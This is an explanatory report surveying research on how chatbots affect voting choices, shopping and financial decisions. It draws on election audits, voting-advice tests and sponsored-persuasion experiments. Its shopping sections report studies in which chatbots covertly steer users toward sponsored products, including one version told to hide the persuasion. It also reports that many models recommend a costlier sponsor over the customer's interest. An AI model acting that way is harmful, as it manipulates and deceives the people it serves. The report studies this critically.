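Only the first column has much evidence to support it. The experiments on default answers measured opinions rather than votes, so the shares of people who switch, and the direction they switch in, are guesses. They would also vary between races. Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and such people tend to be the hardest to persuade. This is a good reason to expect little switching in a presidential race, but a weaker one in a race for county judge, where even an engaged voter may know nothing about the candidates. Claude's users also wanted help deciding most often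 in races of that kind, so a chatbot may have its largest effects on results that attract little attention.

### Why shared errors add up

A chatbot can mislead many voters without affecting the result if its errors have no consistent direction. It might understate one candidate's experience to one voter and the opponent's experience to another. If each of the 15,000 people who switched in the example were equally likely to go either way, the switches would nearly cancel out, leaving a typical imbalance of about √15,000, or 122 votes. The 70–30 split leaves an imbalance of 6,000 votes, roughly 50 times as large.

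The difference between the effects of random errors and a shared lean grows with the size of the electorate. With 100 times as many voters, random errors would typically produce an imbalance ten times larger, while a shared lean would produce one 100 times larger.

Competition between chatbots reduces this problem only if they lean in different directions. If voters were divided equally among five chatbots, each producing a 70–30 split in favour of a candidate chosen by coin toss, the typical imbalance would be about 2,700 votes (1,200 × √5). That is less than half the 6,000 votes from a common lean, but still far more than 122. The models that Röttger and colleagues tested leaned the same way on most issues, so real chatbots are less independent than coin tosses. People who replace many different newspapers, leaflets and friends with a few similar chatbots therefore lose some of the variety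 that made their sources' errors cancel out.

A sycophantic chatbot that tells liberals and conservatives alike that they are right may make both groups more certain without changing vote totals much. It could still help one side if that side's supporters used chatbots more, or if they would otherwise have been more likely to change their minds.

### What campaigns pay, and how they try to influence chatbots

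Campaigns spend large sums on changing votes, so they have reason to use chatbots if these are cheaper than other methods. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes experiments by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues. In the first, 5,150 people watched an unrelated video, spent three minutes watching a teacher argue for an immigration policy, or talked about the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teacher and the chatbot were about equally persuasive, immediately and five weeks later. A second experiment on three other issues found either no consistent difference or a slight advantage for the human.

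Chen and colleagues then used simulations to estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. At those prices, persuading 6,000 people would cost $288,000 to $450,000 with a chatbot and $600,000 with traditional methods. However, the experiments measured agreement with policies, and someone who changes their mind about a policy may still vote for the same candidate.

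The researchers also found that traditional methods can currently reach more people. A campaign can buy an advertisement during a football match, but it cannot easily get viewers to start a conversation with its chatbot. Newer models are more persuasive than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which should lower the cost of persuading each person who takes part, but campaigns would still have to get people to take part.

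Some campaigns try to get around this by having AI start the conversation. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), a growing number used AI to exchange text messages with voters before the midterms. These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used them even though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI". Voters can ignore these messages, as they can any other campaign text.

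Campaigns can also try to change the answers voters get from ordinary chatbots. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a campaign can publish pages that are easy for them to find and quote. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation. Velez and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report from July 2026, by Stuart Thompson and Tiffany Hsu, on politicians' attempts to change what chatbots say about them.

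Velez and colleagues think biased sources could have larger effects than the hidden instructions they tested. One reason to agree is that the slanted material would appear when a voter asked about the candidate, so the campaign would not have to wait for a chance to bring the candidate up. The campaign would intend this influence, even if the chatbot's developer knew nothing about it. The method may work best in minor races, where a candidate's own pages could be most of what a search finds.

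## What happens when voters ask a chatbot how to vote

Voters could ask a computer which party suited them long before chatbots existed. Voting advice applications are websites that ask people whether they agree with a set of political statements and show how closely each party's positions match theirs. *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)* traces them to the StemWijzer, a Dutch paper questionnaire of the late 1980s. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues report in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* that more than half of voters used these applications before recent elections in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden. A small minority of voters now ask similar questions of general-purpose chatbots, which work very differently.

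### A fixed rule and an improvised answer

The organisers of a voting advice application record each party's position on every statement in advance. The software then measures the distance between the user's answer and each party's, as *Enhancing the design of voting advice applications with BERT language model* explains. If answers run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), a simple version of the rule is:

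match = 1 − (sum of the differences ÷ largest possible sum)

Suppose a user answers 5, 2, 4 and 1 to four statements. Party A's recorded answers are 4, 2, 5 and 1, so the differences add up to 2. The largest possible sum is 16, or 4 for each statement, so the match is 1 − 2/16, or about 88%. Party B's answers are 1, 4, 4 and 3, so the differences add up to 8 and the match is 50%.

The same answers always give the same result, and anyone who has the rule and the parties' recorded positions can check it. *A Global Voting Advice Application for the US Election* points out that the wording and choice of statements can change the results, so the designers still have some influence. In the example, dropping the first statement would raise party B's match from 50% to 67%.

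A general-purpose chatbot has no such rule. It writes each reply anew, with some randomness in its choice of words, and if it searches the web, it may find different sources each time. In *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), the Berlin-based civil liberties group Liberties reports giving ChatGPT the same list of political views several times and asking how well they matched each Hungarian party. One reply gave a 25–35% match with MSZP, and another gave 60–70%. A user can ask the chatbot to explain its figure, but the explanation is also generated text rather than a record of a calculation.

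A chatbot can answer follow-up questions and discuss local contests that no voting advice application covers. It can also get the voting rules wrong, match people to the wrong party or tell them whom to choose. A chatbot that avoids one of these problems may still have another.

### Wrong facts about voting

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. For each of ten US states, they asked each model 15 ordinary questions about voting, such as how to vote by mail, and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims. They asked each question in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers, and compared the answers to the ordinary questions with official information.

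In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as November 4, a day late. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete in English and 82% in Spanish. The figures for Muse Spark were 61% and 38%.

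The models handled the leading questions, such as those based on rumours of election fraud, better than questions about how to cast a ballot. In English, no model endorsed the false or misleading claims more than 4% of the time.

The 12% figure probably overstates the national error rate, because the researchers picked states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute. They also tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the consumer apps.

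States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports fewer errors. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's AI search summaries contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, none did. By then Google had begun to replace many of its election summaries with lists of links, which make no claims, but that does not explain ChatGPT's improvement.

States United counted omissions separately. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, partly because candidates were still entering the races. It mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers. A missing name can matter as much as a false statement, because a voter who relies on the list won't consider that candidate.

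Other tests found far more errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one error. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. States United mostly asked about topics such as registration and dates, which official websites cover, while Forum AI's questions came from a wide range of news topics. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported on an earlier test in which expert raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. One inaccurate answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message.

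Errors of this kind affect whether people vote more than whom they vote for. They could still favour one side if they mostly affect one group of voters, and the gap between English and Spanish shows that errors can affect groups unequally. None of these audits checked whether anyone missed a deadline because of a chatbot.

### Matching people to the wrong party

Shortly before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked four chatbots for voting advice on behalf of invented voters. It based the voters' profiles on established voting advice applications and tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat, according to Firstpost. The authority's press release, *AP warns* (2025), reports that either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came first in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% with one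 chatbot.

The 56% figure alone does not prove that the chatbots were wrong, because it depends on how many of the invented voters held views close to those two parties. Better evidence is that four smaller parties, the BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK, almost never came first, even when a profile matched one of them exactly.

According to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, the authority said the chatbots were clearly biased but "not deliberately" so. This is therefore probably a case of influence without intent. The chatbots pushed voters away from the centre and toward both ends of the political spectrum, whereas researchers have found a left-wing lean in many models' answers on single issues.

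Liberties ran a similar test in March 2026, before Hungary's parliamentary election. It took the exact positions of the governing party, Fidesz, and its main challenger, Tisza, from a Hungarian voting advice application. It presented each party's positions to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini as a voter's own views and asked "Who should I vote for?" ten times.

| Chatbot and profile | Answers that picked out the matching party | Answers that mentioned Tisza |
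|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Fidesz profile | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ChatGPT, Tisza profile | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini, Fidesz profile | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemini, Tisza profile | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Ten answers is a small sample, but the difference between Gemini's results for the two parties is too large to be chance. Outdated information may be part of the cause, since every answer to the Tisza profile discussed parties that were not running. It can't be the whole cause for Gemini, which usually mentioned Tisza but still did not match the profile's views to the party.

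ChatGPT named the Democratic Coalition as the closest match in half of its answers to the Tisza profile. According to polls, that party had no significant chance of reaching the 5% of votes needed to enter parliament, so someone who followed the advice would probably have wasted their vote. Tisza went on to win a two-thirds majority. In *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, Simon does not claim that the chatbots affected the result, but warns that bad advice could matter more in a closer election.

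Both audits used profiles that copied a party's positions, which should be the easiest kind to match. Real voters tend to hold a mix of views and care about some more than others. Liberties also criticises the chatbots for ignoring tactical voting, though a conventional application that only compares policy positions ignores it too.

### Recommending a candidate outright

The developers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude train them to avoid political answers that could reveal a bias, but users can often get past a refusal by rephrasing the question. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Chris Johnson, a libertarian in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidate in Georgia's Republican primary was the most libertarian. ChatGPT didn't name one until Johnson told it to go by the candidates' voting history. It then suggested Brad Raffensperger, who was running for governor. Johnson said afterwards, "I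 am not sure that everything was correct."

In the Hungarian test, only Gemini explicitly recommended a party, and only for the Fidesz profile. The other answers analysed the options in a way that favoured certain parties, sometimes right after declining to give advice. Liberties suspects that the initial caution makes the rest of the answer sound more trustworthy, but did not test this on users. The research on hedging described earlier gives this idea mixed support at best, since first-person hedges made people less likely to agree with an answer.

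Whether a chatbot is wrong to recommend a candidate depends on who supplies the criteria. Johnson supplied both the value and the evidence to judge it by, so a correct answer would only have saved some reading. If a user photographs a ballot and asks only whom to vote for, the chatbot has to supply the criteria itself, and any political lean it has can decide the answer. Refusing to name a candidate doesn't solve this if the chatbot then describes one more favourably than the rest.

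### Experiments with purpose-built guides

Audits examine what chatbots write but don't track what voters do with it. The experiments that do track voters have mostly used special chatbots built on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in vetted documents and the model writes its answer from them.

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot in an experiment with 1,463 Californians before the November 2024 election. Each participant considered one of three ballot propositions, on the minimum wage, rent control, or penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half could consult BallotBot, which ran on GPT-4o mini and answered only from the state's official voter guide. The other half had the guide itself. Everyone then took a quiz with their source open beside the questions.

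BallotBot's users correctly answered 89% of the questions whose answers were deep in the guide, while the guide's readers correctly answered 76%. The two groups did equally well on basic questions. BallotBot's users were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer, though this may only be because they gave fewer wrong answers.

The quiz measured how well people could find information more than how much they learned. About a third of the messages to BallotBot were quiz questions that participants pasted in. A week later, the two groups scored the same when they answered questions without either source.

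After the election, 913 participants reported whether and how they had voted. BallotBot had no detectable effect on turnout. Its users were 1, 9 and 9 percentage points more likely to vote yes on the three propositions, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Ash and colleagues conclude that the chatbot did not change voting decisions, but their data are too imprecise to show this. Only 240 people reported a vote on the penalties proposition, so the true effect there could have been anything from a 3-point fall in support to a 21-point rise.

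Semra Sevi and colleagues built a chatbot for young people with no party affiliation that explains where the parties stand on the issues each user cares about. It draws on official party documents, according to *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025). Macdonald (2026) reports that in three experiments with nearly 2,900 people under 35, the chatbot raised participants' knowledge of party positions by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and 4 points on others. It had little effect on party preference or voting intention. Sevi suggests that polarisation in the United States may have discouraged participants from aligning with either party.

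A third guide did appear to influence people's choices. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment during the 2024 election with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Some used an AI guide based on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan source of election information, and the rest used any source they liked. Those with the AI guide reported a greater intention to vote and less hostility between parties, and they chose candidates who better matched their policy preferences. The summary gives no effect sizes, and people who intend to vote don't always do so. The better match suggests that some people switched candidates, but they could also have adjusted their policy views to suit a candidate they already liked.

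### Why an average can hide changed votes

As the previous section showed, conventional voting advice applications can lead people to switch their votes in opposite directions. These switches cancel out in the totals, so an experiment that compares only totals won't detect them. BallotBot could have had a similar effect without changing the yes vote total, if it gave some people reasons to support a proposition and others reasons to oppose it.

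Germann and colleagues dealt with this problem in an experiment with more than 3,000 British voters around the 2024 general election. They sent one group through a voting advice application and asked the other the same policy questions without showing a result, so they knew what advice each participant had received or would have received. People's party preferences moved toward the advice. The effect weakened with time but was still substantial after the election, and the advice changed the votes of undecided voters. When the researchers ignored the advice and counted how many people switched parties, as earlier studies had done, the effect disappeared.

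Germann and colleagues found no evidence that the application raised turnout. *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)* cites an analysis of 22 earlier studies which found that such applications do raise turnout. But Germann and colleagues point out that most of the favourable evidence comes from studies without random assignment, where people who use an application may already be keener to vote.

Developers can also add a chatbot to a conventional voting advice application without replacing the rule that produces its advice. Kamoen and Liebrecht's *I Need a CAVAA* (2022) describes a version that let users ask a chatbot what the political statements meant before responding. In an experiment with 229 people, those who had the chatbot answered more factual questions correctly than those who used the ordinary version.

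### Help for uninformed voters, or influence without accountability

Many voters face choices they know almost nothing about. Robert Siebelink, a Californian Democrat, had 61 candidates for governor to consider, as well as less prominent races. He filled in his ballot with Claude's help in under half an hour and called it "the most informed voting that I have ever done". Conventional voting advice applications tend to attract people who already follow politics, and a chatbot that people use for other things might reach those who don't. Yamil Velez, a political scientist who worked on the chatbot for young voters, told The New York Times that it matters what voters would do without a chatbot, because few will spend hours researching their options. Velez said that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary web search, but that AI tools have since become more accurate.

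The opposing view is that a few companies are gaining influence over votes by a method nobody outside can check. Voting advice applications are influential too, and most people in the Netherlands use them. But a party that thinks StemWijzer has placed it wrongly can point to the statement and ask for a correction, whereas the CDA has no equivalent way to find out why chatbots hardly ever recommend it. Velez also thinks current chatbots favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find.

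Much of this disagreement arises because the studies tested different products. The encouraging experiments tested guides that answered from vetted documents, while the worst audit results come from general-purpose chatbots, the kind most people use. BallotBot's success is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT informs voters well, and the Hungarian results are no reason to distrust BallotBot.

What voters would have done without the chatbot matters just as much. A Dutch voter who asks a chatbot instead of using StemWijzer is probably giving up a better source, but a Californian who would have guessed in the race for county judge may gain even from an unreliable answer.

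Both sides could also be right, because a chatbot could help more people vote in line with their views and still make the election result less fair. Suppose that half of 1,000 voters have views that fit party A and half have views that fit party B. Without the chatbot, 40% of each half vote for the party that suits them less, so 600 people vote in line with their views and the result is a fair 500–500 tie. Now suppose they all follow a chatbot that gives the right advice to everyone who fits party A but tells half of those who fit party B to vote for A. The number who vote in line with their views rises to 750, but party A wins by 750 votes to 250.

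A trial that could settle the matter would therefore need to measure how many people choose the party closest to their views and whether the remaining mistakes favour one side. Researchers would first record people's views and usual sources, then randomly give some a general-purpose chatbot, some a conventional application and some nothing, and keep a copy of the advice. The Stanford experiment had the closest comparison to this, because its control group used the sources they preferred. The same team plans to compare VoteMate, a nonpartisan AI assistant, with other tools that voters use, and to audit it against leading models. The University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes another trial, which is comparing a chatbot called CivicChats with alternatives that don't use one. That trial will measure how well people understand ballot measures and justify their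 positions, but testing whether general-purpose chatbots favour one side would also require tracking how people vote.

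## How chatbots change what people buy

Shoppers often read AI-written text without using a chatbot, because sites such as Amazon and TripAdvisor show AI summaries of customer reviews. Even if nobody told the LLM to sell anything, its summaries have to leave something out, and the omissions can change what people buy. A company can also influence shoppers more deliberately by telling its chatbot to favour a sponsor's products, and experiments suggest that this influence can be very strong.

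### Summaries that drop the reservations

Suppose a customer writes: "This kettle boils a litre in three minutes and looks lovely. The handle gets too hot to hold, though, and the lid has started to stick. I'd buy a different one next time." An LLM might condense this to "A fast, attractive kettle with a slightly stiff lid." Nothing in the summary is invented, but it omits the hot handle and the customer's verdict, which makes a negative review read like a recommendation.

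*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLM summaries of product reviews affect shoppers' willingness to buy. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or LLM summaries of them, for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading an original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

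The paper's abstract and the university's press release say that people were "32% more likely" to buy, but the 32 is a difference in percentage points. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* gives the rates as 83.7% and 52.3%, a difference of 31.4 points. The first rate is 60% higher than the second.

Neither figure describes the effect of a typical summary, because Alessa and colleagues used only summaries in which the LLM had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. In the paper's first version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), four models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and GPT-4o-mini labelled every review and summary as positive, neutral or negative. Only about 4% of each model's summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. If the other summaries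 had no effect, the average increase in willingness to buy would be about 0.04 × 32, or 1.3 percentage points.

Even that may be too high, because many summaries made a good review sound less positive. Across all label changes, three of the models made reviews more negative about as often as more positive, while the fourth made them more negative over twice as often as more positive. The published paper added newer models and reports that sentiment changed in 26.42% of cases, but that figure counts changes in both directions and includes summaries of news interviews.

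The labels are also crude. In the paper's example, a customer praises a tablet's apps and price, complains about its storage and battery, and ends up returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary negative, so the paper counted the change as a distortion, although the summary arguably captured the customer's verdict better than the neutral label did.

Participants didn't spend their own money, and the task may have made them easy to sway. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes the task as a choice between two brands of the same household product, such as a water filter or a video doorbell. If that description is right, 52% is close to the 50% expected from people with no preference, and the experiment shows that a misleading summary can change which brand people pick rather than whether they buy anything.

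### Review summaries on real sites

AI summaries that combine many reviews may be more positive than the reviews themselves. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 American hotels with 96,630 guest reviews. On a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was larger for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, where guests most need a warning.

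Part of this gap may come from the scoring software, VADER, which adds up the positive and negative words in a text and compresses the total to fit the scale. A paragraph that collects the praise from a hundred reviews can score close to 1 even if it mentions some complaints, while a few angry guests can pull down the average of the separate reviews. The difference between good and bad hotels is harder to explain this way, though good hotels' reviews already score high, which leaves less room for a summary to score higher.

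Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's review summaries give too much weight to fake reviews. The software looks for themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews have more themes in common because they resemble one another more than real ones do. The fake reviewers intend to mislead, but nobody designed the summaries to help them.

Unlike these two studies, *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, observed what people bought. It reports a nine-month field experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car-selling site. The site randomly showed each user either no review summary or one of six versions. The versions gave either strengths and weaknesses or only strengths, and credited AI, a human editor or nobody. Each of the seven groups had between 21,000 and 23,000 people.

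| Summary on the page | Dealer appointments | Cars bought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,741 | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, no label | 1,752 | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, "human" label | 1,709 | 97 |
| Strengths and weaknesses, "AI" label | 2,164 | 38 |
| Strengths only, no label | 1,934 | 85 |
| Strengths only, "human" label | 1,905 | 110 |
| Strengths only, "AI" label | 1,768 | 87 |

Without a label, leaving out the weaknesses led to about 10% more dealer appointments. Purchases rose from 70 to 85, which could easily be chance. These increases are much smaller than the one in the San Diego experiment, probably because people examine a car that costs about $62,000 much more carefully and visit a dealer before they pay.

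On summaries that included weaknesses, the AI label raised appointments but cut purchases from 70 to 38. Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers expect AI to have processed many reviews, so they take both the praise and the complaints more seriously, and the complaints matter more when it's time to pay. This explanation is tentative because each group had so few sales. Holtz, who commented on the research, named its statistical inference among the main things to improve.

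### Brands that a chatbot recommends

When someone asks ChatGPT which running watch to buy, it may name Garmin, Coros and Polar. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) examines what people do next, using a panel of volunteers in two English-speaking markets who shared their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

Simply counting visits after a brand's name appears would be misleading, because chatbots often mention brands that people already use, as in "your Netflix download". Across all mentions, visits to the brand's own site were already rising before the chatbot replied. Iannelli and Ai therefore looked at people who had not searched for the brand or visited its pages in the previous week. They compared each person's behaviour in the seven days after the reply with the same person's behaviour in three earlier weeks:

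increase = share who act in the week after the reply − average share who act in the earlier weeks

They also used a small language model to separate recommendations from passing mentions.

| Action within a week | Earlier weeks | After a recommendation | Increase (percentage points) | Increase after a passing mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for the brand on Google | 2.9% | 7.2% | 4.3 | 1.8 |
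| Visiting the brand's site | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Visiting its page at a retailer | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Someone who asks about watches is probably shopping for one and might have looked up Garmin anyway. To check this, Iannelli and Ai looked at competing brands that the chatbot's reply did not name. Searches for these brands rose by only 0.6 points and visits to their sites by 0.3, compared with 4.4 and 2.7 for the brands it recommended. A general interest in watches would have raised all of them. The gap for retailer pages was smaller (0.8 points against 0.3) and could be due to chance.

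This can't rule out that people were already interested in the particular brand. A runner whose friend has just praised Garmin may ask a chatbot about watches, see Garmin recommended and then search for it because of the friend. Only an experiment that randomized the recommendations could rule that out. The panel also doesn't record purchases, and people often visit a retailer's page without buying anything. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject, and they don't disclose how many people are in the panel.

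Even so, this is some of the best available evidence that chatbots' everyday recommendations change behaviour. It also suggests shops will underestimate the effect, because most of these people reach them through an ordinary search. Iannelli and Ai cite research by Kaiser and Schulze that instead counted visits and sales through links in ChatGPT's answers and found that both were still low.

### A chatbot that works for the seller

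Companies have begun to sell advertising around AI answers. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) report in *Just Ask for a Table* that Google extended advertising to its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year.

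People can see where an advertisement beside a chatbot's answer starts and ignore it, much as they can with one beside search results. They can't do this if the chatbot recommends the sponsor's product in the answer itself. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how much difference that makes. They asked 2,012 people who often read e-books to choose one to keep from a catalogue of real Kindle titles. A fifth of the titles, picked at random, were "sponsored", so if sponsorship had no effect, people would choose a sponsored title about 20% of the time.

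Some people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One version of the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. The other three were told to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. Of these, one had no further conditions, one came with a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand, and one was told to hide what it was doing.

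| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with label and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the products a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Scores were low mostly because many people noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any, but about 80% of the products they named were sponsored. Hiding the persuasion made it harder to notice but also less effective, so a company that hid it to avoid complaints would give up some sales.

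The label and warning together lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could range from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase. A label may help a little, but more than half of the people shown one still chose a sponsored book.

Afterwards, participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had a persuasive chatbot, by 3.2 points where the chatbot had only listed sponsored books first, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the sponsorship label all along.

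Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that people mostly stood by their choices. But more than 60% of every group preferred a dollar to the book, so few people can have cared much which book they got, and that may also have made them easy to persuade. The researchers also picked the sponsored books at random, so on average they were as good as the others. A real sponsor might pay to promote a product that is overpriced or that few people would otherwise choose, and steering shoppers toward it could do them more harm.

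The effect is far larger than that of the hidden arguments about universal basic income described earlier, perhaps because shoppers start the conversation to get a recommendation.

### What placement and wording contribute

When the chatbot listed sponsored books first, the share of readers who chose one was only 4.4 percentage points higher than with search, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade readers raised that share by a further 34.4 points, although the page looked the same. Most of the effect must therefore come from what the chatbot wrote, including which books it praised and how it connected them to the reader's tastes.

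Iannelli and Ai's results fit this. Brands that a chatbot recommended gained two to three times as much as brands it mentioned neutrally, while a brand's position among those mentioned made no reliable difference. A default answer could then influence purchases just by sounding enthusiastic about a brand, even if its order is random and nobody has paid for it. However, the book experiment may understate how much order matters, because sponsored titles gained little from a high position even in ordinary search, perhaps because keen readers are willing to look through a list.

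Wording can also promote products for reasons other than profit. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) asked 529 people to choose an instant coffee or a hotel from options that matched their preferences, each with an explanation written by an LLM. Adding facts about sustainability to the explanations did not alone change what people chose. The share who chose a sustainable option rose significantly, to 69%, when the LLM framed the same facts more persuasively, and to 67% when it said that other people choose such products.

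People rated the plain facts favourably but did not act on them, so asking shoppers what they think of an explanation is a poor way to find out whether it influences them. The method is also honest only if its claims are true, so a hotel site needs evidence that most people pick the greener room before it tells guests that they do.

AI advice can also make people less swayed by how options are presented. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested 3,793 British and American adults on four common biases, including the decoy effect, in which adding a poor third option makes one of the other two look better. AI advice could reduce bias, but how well it did so depended on the AI's design and the type of bias.

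### How models respond to a sponsor

Salvi and colleagues directly told their chatbots to persuade. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested whether a hint is enough. They told each of 23 models that it worked for a travel site with sponsors, then had a simulated customer ask it for a flight. The sponsor's flight cost about twice as much as the alternative. According to the marketing company Goodie, 18 of the models recommended the sponsor's flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. In another test, where the customer had already chosen a different airline's flight, GPT-5.1 still brought up the sponsored alternative in 94% of cases, according to FeedBagel's *Study Finds Most AI Chatbots Prioritize Ad Revenue Over User Welfare* (2026).

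Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on ten open models and two from OpenAI, with 100 simulated requests each. The sponsored flight to Mumbai cost $1,200–1,500, while an unsponsored flight with a similar schedule cost $500–700. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with rates from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-4o recommended it 45% of the time, compared with about 71% in the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had updated the model between the two studies.

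The exact rates are easily distorted by measurement errors. Maier and colleagues' first attempt gave a rate of only 4.7%, because the LLM that classified the replies ran out of space before reaching a verdict and the software recorded the replies as "unclear". But the broad result, that many models favour a sponsor at the customer's expense after a mild hint, held up on a mostly different set of models.

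A sponsor can also gain from the questions a chatbot asks. Suppose a shopper cares most about sound, and a rival's headphones have the best sound while the sponsor's have the longest battery life. If the assistant asks only "Which matters more, comfort or battery life?", the shopper's main preference never comes up. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this on simulated shoppers. A second model, which was not told who the sponsor was, made the recommendation. It picked the sponsored product in 40% of cases after neutral questions and in 70% after deliberately one-sided ones. Telling the questioner that the platform would benefit from a sale changed nothing, so the bias appeared only when Li asked for it. Even then, the final recommendation looked reasonable, because it followed from what the shopper had said.

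Customers may be able to protect themselves from biased recommendations with one extra sentence. When Maier and colleagues had the simulated customer first ask for a neutral table comparing the options, the open models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%, and the OpenAI models' from 53.0% to zero. A table puts the two prices side by side, which makes it hard to justify recommending a similar flight at double the price.

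These figures count sponsored recommendations, so a reply that gave the table and recommended nothing would also count as a success. The choice was unusually clear, with two similar flights at very different prices. A table is less decisive when products differ in ways that are hard to measure, such as how enjoyable a book is. It also can't help a shopper if the chatbot leaves out the sponsor's cheaper rival.

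## How chatbots change financial decisions

Choosing a savings plan has higher stakes than choosing a book, and savers may wait decades to find out whether the advice they got was good. But many savers get no professional advice, so even an imperfect answer from a chatbot could leave them better off.

### How many people ask

The soundest figures come from a Gallup poll of 5,075 US adults aged 21 and over. According to The Commercial Record's *Adults Using AI for Financial Help but Few Trust It* (2026), Gallup conducted it in March and April 2026 with a panel designed to represent the population. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reports that three quarters of adults had sought financial guidance in the past year. Of these, 73% did their own internet research, 35% asked family, 32% consulted a professional adviser and 18% used AI tools. This means 13 or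 14% of all adults used AI tools for financial guidance.

Other surveys give much higher figures. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) cites one in which 51% of 4,000 US consumers had used AI for financial advice or information. The wording probably explains part of the gap, since someone who asks a chatbot what a bond is has obtained information but may not consider it guidance.

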